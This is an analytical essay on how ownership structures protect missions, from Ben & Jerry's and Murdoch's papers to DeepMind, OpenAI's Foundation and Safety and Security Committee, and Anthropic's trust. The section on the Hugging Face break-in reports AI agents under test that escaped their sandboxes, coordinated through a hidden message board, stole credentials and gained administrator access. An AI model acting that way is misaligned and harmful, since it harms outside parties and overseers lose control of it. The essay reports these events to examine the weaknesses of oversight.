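Magnum has acted before the outcome is known. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation entirely. In July, the foundation had said its operations were at risk unless its funding was restored, while Magnum insisted that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

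The new directors have experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, as Mirza (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*. According to Wells-Spackman (2026) in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, and a spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors may turn out to be committed activists. But the board was supposed to stay independent by having directors choose their successors, and the previous directors did not choose these.

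Mittal sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they had vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Some of the accusations may be true, but the agreement left it to the other independent directors to decide whether she should go.

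The owner overrode the board on the West Bank and, as things stand, has also overridden the board's independence. The protection against removal lasted 25 years under Unilever but less than two weeks under Magnum.

### Two newspapers whose editors resigned

Rupert Murdoch made similar promises when he bought The Times of London in 1981 and The Wall Street Journal in 2007. Both times, an independent body gained the right to approve the appointment and dismissal of editors. The promise at The Times looked stronger because the British government made it a condition of allowing the sale without a full competition inquiry.

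Harold Evans, the first editor Murdoch appointed at The Times, lasted about a year. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign, and Evans held out for several days before agreeing. The independent directors could have refused to approve a dismissal, but a resignation didn't need their approval. Evans could have forced a vote and might have won, but he would then have been editing the paper for an owner who controlled its budget and wanted him gone.

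Much the same happened in New York. The Bancroft family, which controlled the Journal's parent company, had secured a five-member special committee as part of the sale. Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned in April 2008, four months after Murdoch's News Corporation took over. The committee complained publicly that it had learned of his departure too late, but did not try to reverse it. It then approved Murdoch's choice of successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked an appointment or a dismissal.

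The Times directors eventually managed to delay the owner's choice of editor by about eight months, but they did not change who got the job. James Harding resigned as editor in December 2012, saying that News Corporation had made clear it wanted someone else. The directors declined to confirm John Witherow as his replacement because they worried that the company was preparing to merge The Times with The Sunday Times. Witherow served as acting editor until they approved him the following autumn. In 2022 the government released the company from the 1981 conditions at the company's request.

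In both newsrooms, the owner evaded the promise by making the editor want to leave. A better contract would treat a resignation under pressure as a dismissal and require the editor to meet the independent body alone before leaving. Even then, it would be hard to protect an editor who preferred a quiet exit and a payoff to a long fight with the owner.

### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly agreed to sell on condition that Google set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a confidential agreement would give the ethics board control of artificial general intelligence if DeepMind ever built it. On paper, that power went further than any that Ben & Jerry's directors had.

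But Google never published the agreement or named the ethics board's members. According to published accounts, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX's offices, with Elon Musk among those present. There is no public record that it met again or used its power. Because that power depended on an invention that did not yet exist, Google could let the board lapse without openly breaking its promise.

DeepMind's founders then sought a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure, and negotiated with Google over it for several years. In 2017 they told staff that they planned to separate from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives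 would review DeepMind's work instead.

The founders had little bargaining power left. It had been greatest in 2014, before they signed the sale to Google. DeepMind now relied on Google's money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the laboratory, its computers and its research.

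A smaller outside panel at DeepMind did more visible work. Its unpaid reviewers examined the company's projects with British hospitals and published critical reports in 2017 and 2018. The panel depended on a corporate structure that Google was free to change, and it ended after Google decided to absorb the health team.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. The oversight bodies Google has since described, a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, are internal. They may well improve decisions, but their members work for the company whose decisions they review, and Google can reorganise or abolish the councils.

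In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining its new principles. He argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. He may have changed his mind as the world changed, or he may have been speaking as an executive of the company that bought his. An ethics board with outside members and a right to publish could at least have asked him which explanation was correct.

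## OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI had from the start the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use, which DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

### The original design

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to reduce the danger of a race by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The terms would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it has never publicly invoked the promise.

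Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and gave investors and employees a claim on the company's profits but no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose governing agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Most board members could not hold a financial stake in the company.

The agreement also capped what investors could earn. If an investor put in an amount I with a cap of c times, and the stake would have earned R without a cap, then

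investor's return = min(R, cI)

and the nonprofit received the rest. Under the old rules, the cap could be as high as 100 times the original stake, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. At that level, somebody who had put in $10 million could take at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion went to the nonprofit. Besides sharing out the money, a cap weakens the motive for drift, because investors who have reached it gain nothing from a more profitable but more dangerous choice. OpenAI had reportedly agreed by 2023 to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in about four years.

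The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time and for any reason, without consulting investors. No shareholders could vote the directors out in response, and Altman had no super-voting shares to protect him. On paper, this was a stronger check on a leader than Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX has today.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people, because three directors had left that year and the others had not agreed on replacements. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority took four votes, so outvoting Altman and Brockman required all four other directors to agree.

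On Friday 17 November, those four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out about a minute before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed him.

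On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees had money at stake too, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at around $86 billion. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's safety practices. When executives warned that the directors might destroy the company, Toner reportedly answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

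On Sunday Altman came to the office as a visitor to negotiate. Murati now wanted him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

In an open letter on Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

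Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

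The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, and no court or shareholder vote overturned his dismissal, but hardly anyone would have stayed to work for his replacement. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible, because it gave them somewhere to go together, with plenty of computing power and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The pending share sale gave them a reason to hurry. The board used a power that Altman couldn't remove, but his allies got the decision reversed in less than five days.

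### A badly used power or an empty one

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full findings. The board that commissioned the review had been formed as a result of Altman's return, and he rejoined it when the review ended.

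Many people think the directors handled Altman's dismissal badly and that a competent board could have made the same decision last. The directors had no permanent successor ready, never properly explained the decision to staff, and hadn't won over their most important partner. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo on Altman's alleged dishonesty, but he testified in 2025 that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. Within three days of the dismissal, he and the first interim chief executive had both changed sides.

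Toner has argued that the directors had to act in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. She has said that he kept the board poorly informed for years, and that it learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the directors could not have prepared Microsoft and the staff without warning Altman, so some of the clumsiness was due to their weak position. She and McCauley later concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

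Better preparation would surely have helped OpenAI's board. A detailed account of Altman's alleged dishonesty might have divided the staff, and a respected successor might have persuaded some of them to stay. But dismissing Altman would still have endangered the share sale, and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire anyone who left. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the company's board within weeks, but it had a former chief executive ready to take over and left the company's managers in place. Novo Nordisk also had patents and factories that departing employees couldn't take to a rival, while OpenAI's most valuable assets were the employees themselves.

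### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

Investors then pressed for a more conventional company. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank later reserved the right to reduce a much larger investment if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science, but it would no longer have any special say over safety.

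OpenAI couldn't easily restructure without the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it held its assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in this case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own financial adviser. In May 2025, after pressure from her and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Negotiations over the terms continued until 28 October, when the restructuring took effect and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

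Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring, compared OpenAI's old structure, the first proposal and the final structure in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The table adapts part of that comparison.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, can remove them and approves safety decisions |
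| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance them at best | Mission alone counts on safety and security |
| Profit above the caps | Went to the nonprofit | No provision | Goes to shareholders |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No provision | No special right |
| Nonprofit's equity | About 2%, plus profit above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |
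| Promise to stop and assist | In the charter | No provision | The company adopted the charter |

The attorneys general secured much more than the first proposal offered, but the nonprofit still lost its general control of the business and its special claim on AGI. Under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to commercialise it. The promise to stop and assist remains, but Not For Private Gain notes that it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly.

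Whether the nonprofit made a good financial bargain depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total value the company eventually pays out and C the most that all the capped investors and employees together could have received. Ignoring its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old rules once V exceeded C. It now receives about 0.26V, before any dilution. The old arrangement was therefore better for it if

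V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

So the nonprofit gained if OpenAI was ordinarily successful and lost if it was extremely successful, which was the outcome the caps were meant for. OpenAI has not published enough about the caps to calculate C.

The warrant offsets some of that loss. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it gives the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a starting value of about $500 billion for the whole company and a target of roughly $5 trillion. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution. That is an odd incentive for a guardian, and Patagonia and Bosch avoided it.

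### The powers that survived

California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's remaining powers, and Delaware secured largely the same terms.

**Class N shares.** The Foundation holds a special class of share that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, along with the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

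- change the mission in its charter or amend its governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of share with a vote on directors
- change its rules in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, Microsoft had roughly 27% of the equity, and employees and other investors had 47%. If each share carries one vote, these shareholders would need about 90% of their shares to vote together to reach two thirds without the Foundation (66.7/74). They could then remove directors for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

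The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in the shares' rights. The attorney general could use that time to go to court, but the agreement gives him no veto. The Reuters trustees used a similar freedom to waive their ownership limit.

**The mission-only rule.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing normally required of a PBC's directors, but OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that could help somebody build a weapon plainly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not. *Not For Private Gain* criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying.

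OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The SSC is now a committee of the Foundation's board. It can order safety measures, and it can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allow it. The company also agreed to a contract that gives the SSC an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions.

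Kolter can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings. He must also receive any safety information that the company's directors receive. Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the SSC's authority is public. The SSC oversees both the development and deployment of models, but the published terms mention halting only releases, so it isn't clear whether the committee could stop a training run.

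### Two formal delays

The best public evidence of the SSC at work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that other models had been delayed by the committee's requests for more information, and that the committee had met no pushback.

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that it lacks details of when and why the committee acted. The committee has done more than DeepMind's ethics board is known to have done. But if nobody pushed back, the testimony doesn't show what would happen when the company's leaders object. They may have agreed with Kolter each time, or they may have given way because they knew he had the power. Postponing a release is also a much smaller loss to the company than cancelling it, and the right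 to halt a release against the leaders' wishes is still untested.

The Foundation's board is poorly placed to back the committee in a serious dispute with the company. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company, the others would have had to overrule a board they sat on. The overlap was far greater than at the Danish companies that did best in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample.

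Several directors also have business ties to the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, adds that D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the deal with the attorneys general. Altman and Brockman also have stakes in Cerebras. None of this proves that a director put private interests first, but D'Angelo joined the SSC in 2024, and its members are supposed to ignore such interests.

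The SSC's members are all part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anybody to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit has an oversight role, but the description was strange because the nonprofit can stop the company's releases.

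Company employees may do the SSC's research out of public view, but the committee would then depend on the people it is meant to check. The Foundation could change this, because the agreement with California requires the company to give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### The Hugging Face break-in

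In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have cut them off from the internet and one another. According to an account that Not For Private Gain assembled from company statements and news reports, someone could have stopped the agents on several occasions.

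From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks communicated through an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed this that month but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

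Around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents then took part in the attack. Over a weekend they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The company has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests.

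An OpenAI spokesperson said on 24 July that the company was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Overseeing that review is the only role the committee is publicly known to have played. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it heard about the message board in May, the advice in June or the decision to resume in July. The company published a technical report in August. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and called its conduct "reckless", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In November, California sued over the break-in.

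The break-in exposed two weaknesses in the SSC's powers. An internal research model was the main cause, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and a right to halt releases can't prevent harm from a model that no one has yet proposed to release. The second weakness is that Kolter is entitled only to the information the company's directors receive, so if managers don't tell the directors about a problem, they needn't tell him either.

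### Changes to the Preparedness Framework

The SSC judges releases against a policy that the company writes for itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "High" or "Critical" level. The first version, from December 2023, gave the board an explicit right to reverse the leaders' decisions. Under the April 2025 version, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC "provides oversight". OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do so only after confirming that the risk landscape had really changed, but rivalry is one of the most common causes of drift.

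By September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The text still omitted the SSC's right to halt a release. It also had no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to write them before any model reached it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

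OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, and in August it had promised to update the framework. But Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising under pressure. A policy protects leaders from their own impatience much better if they commit to it before they know what they will have to give up than if they write it when the model is nearly ready for release.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It applies mainly to models OpenAI releases, whereas the older Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators and to stopping development at the Critical level until safeguards are ready, while under the newer framework OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Not For Private Gain calls the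 newer framework a watered-down version and doubts that OpenAI will honour the commitments left out of it.

When OpenAI launched the document, it responded to this kind of worry by saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. That is a fair description, but California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, while the promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework depend much more on the company's leaders and the SSC.

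### The training pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work after the break-in. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September.

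A longer interruption soon followed, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. By November, when it described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had also cut off live internet access during frontier training.

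These were sacrifices for a company in a close race, and they count in its leaders' favour. However, OpenAI announced them as its own decisions, and the SSC is not publicly known to have ordered either pause or set the conditions for ending it. If the decisions were the leaders' own, they could have carried on instead. The pauses are evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted in the autumn of 2026, but a guardian is meant for a time when they want something else.

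The SSC had a clearer role in the release of Astra, because it has the final say on new models. It presumably approved the release, but it hasn't publicly said what it asked for. About a week later, Sizov (2026) noted in a Ukrainian news report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the US government's AI standards centre, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI.

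In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He stressed that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

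His appointment gives the SSC a second member who has no duty to the company's shareholders and who knows how its models work. It has less effect on the Foundation's full board because, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the 11 directors still also sit on the company's board. A majority takes six votes, so even if Kolter and Christiano agree, they need the votes of four directors who sit on both boards. The Foundation's board can also narrow the SSC's authority if it gives California's attorney general advance notice of any material change.

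The appointment also met a deadline. The agreement with California required "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. This could naturally be read to mean that someone then on both boards would give up their company seat, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. OpenAI instead added a new person, so nobody had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version just requires two directors who serve only the nonprofit. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which harshly criticizes the timing, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum.

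A committee with two independent members and no visible staff has to rely on what employees tell it. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and warned that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, employees may tell the committee less about any future message board than they did about the last one.

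### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's powers, but Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive it.

New shares would dilute the Foundation's 26% stake and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the stake fell to 15%, for example, the others would need about 78% of their own shares to reach two thirds of the total, down from 90%. Those shareholders still couldn't choose the replacements, but three or four directors who expected to lose their seats might become less willing to support an expensive delay.

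The effect on employees is harder to predict. In 2023 they feared losing one large, scheduled chance to sell their shares. In a listed company they could sell at many other times, so a fight over the chief executive would threaten them less directly. But if the SSC halted a release, the share price would fall within minutes, and everyone with shares could see how much the decision had cost them.

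If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to describe who controls it. Its prospectus would probably explain the Foundation's rights in detail and might finally make the SSC's contract public.

The Foundation may face its hardest decision before OpenAI's shares start trading. When investors balked at WeWork's planned listing, the company halved the votes on Neumann's shares, but that did not win them over. OpenAI's investors could similarly press for changes to the Class N shares. The Foundation's board would then have to decide whether to refuse and risk losing the funding, and most of the people voting would also be directors of the company that needed it.

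## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees, who choose most of the company's directors but don't serve as directors. By contrast, most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The LTBT's trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, as Anthropic noted when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in the summer of 2026.

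### The 2023 design

The documents for an early funding round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. The version it announced in September 2023 was a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose matched the company's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

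The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds got a seat of their own.

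Anthropic said it chose the slow start because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untried structure and thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult. As a result, the trust had no majority while Anthropic grew from a small laboratory into one of the world's most valuable companies.

Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the shares. Notice does not give the trustees a veto, so if they disliked a plan, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace enough directors in time.

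The trustees can also ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit. On paper, this goes further than Zico Kolter's right to information at OpenAI, but the trustees have to know what to ask for. For example, a guardian who didn't know about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using would probably not have known to request a report on it.

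Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must consult the directors and the chief executive first. Each trustee serves a renewable one-year term. Short terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop someone who has stopped doing the job, but also someone who is merely difficult, as a majority of the trustees at Tata did in 2025.

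Anthropic called the trust an experiment and left several ways to change it. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. The second option presumably ended at that point because the trustees would have been negotiating with directors they had chosen. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority grew as the trust gained board seats, but the company did not announce the percentages.

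The arrangement for holding the trustees to their purpose is weaker. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Defenders reply that such a lawsuit would matter only if the trustees broke the trust's own rules, and they may be right. But Morley and colleagues describe no similar right for anyone whose main concern is the mission, and the company and its stockholders would benefit if the trustees did too little.

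### Five classes of stock

By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had separated ownership from control in much more detail. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
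| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different votes, so they shouldn't be added together, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The Class F share decides general resolutions and the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The Class T share decides the other seats and has no vote on anything else that shareholders normally decide.

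Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest partners out of shareholder votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) uses the final prospectus to put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Google and six other technology companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, and five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Class N shares that a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer become Class A shares and gain votes.

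These companies can influence Anthropic without votes because their contracts govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and a guardian who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to take those bills into account.

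### The founders' share

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company's IPO. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A month later, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

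The founders hold their single Class F share through Founder LLC. Its members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven can decide how to vote the share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if no majority of them can agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

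This is safer than giving the same votes to one person. If each founder independently had a one in five chance of drifting, the probability that at least four of the seven would drift is only about 3%. But the founders' chances are surely not independent. They work together, face the same rivals and own large amounts of the same stock, so whatever changes one founder's mind may well change the others'. The group will also shrink. Once only three founders are left, two of them, possibly brother and sister, could direct 50.1% of the vote.

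The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders may also choose to give it up ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by the news site TechCrunch. Like other sunset clauses that depend on a founder's departure, the 90-day rule does nothing about founders who stay and change their minds.

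The share also doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Each had about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and still keep their say. If they honour the pledge, they will have less to gain from a reckless decision but, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would point out, they will also bear less of the cost of a bad one.

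According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms. Shareholders will then elect only one group a year. If the seats open to ordinary shareholders fall in different groups, an investor who bought most of the voting stock would need three annual meetings to win them all, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority of the board. Large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards this century because such boards respond slowly to shareholders, but for Anthropic that slowness is an advantage. It would hardly hinder the trust as long as the trust could still remove its own directors mid-term.

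Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders leave. If he is right, the trust will have the most power over the founders' successors. In that respect it resembles a Danish industrial foundation, although Anthropic set up the trust while its founders were still in charge.

### Who has a majority of seven seats

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote that the founders control. Before the listing, common shareholders chose two directors and investors with preferred stock chose a third, according to loops. The founders have in effect gained the seat that those investors used to fill.

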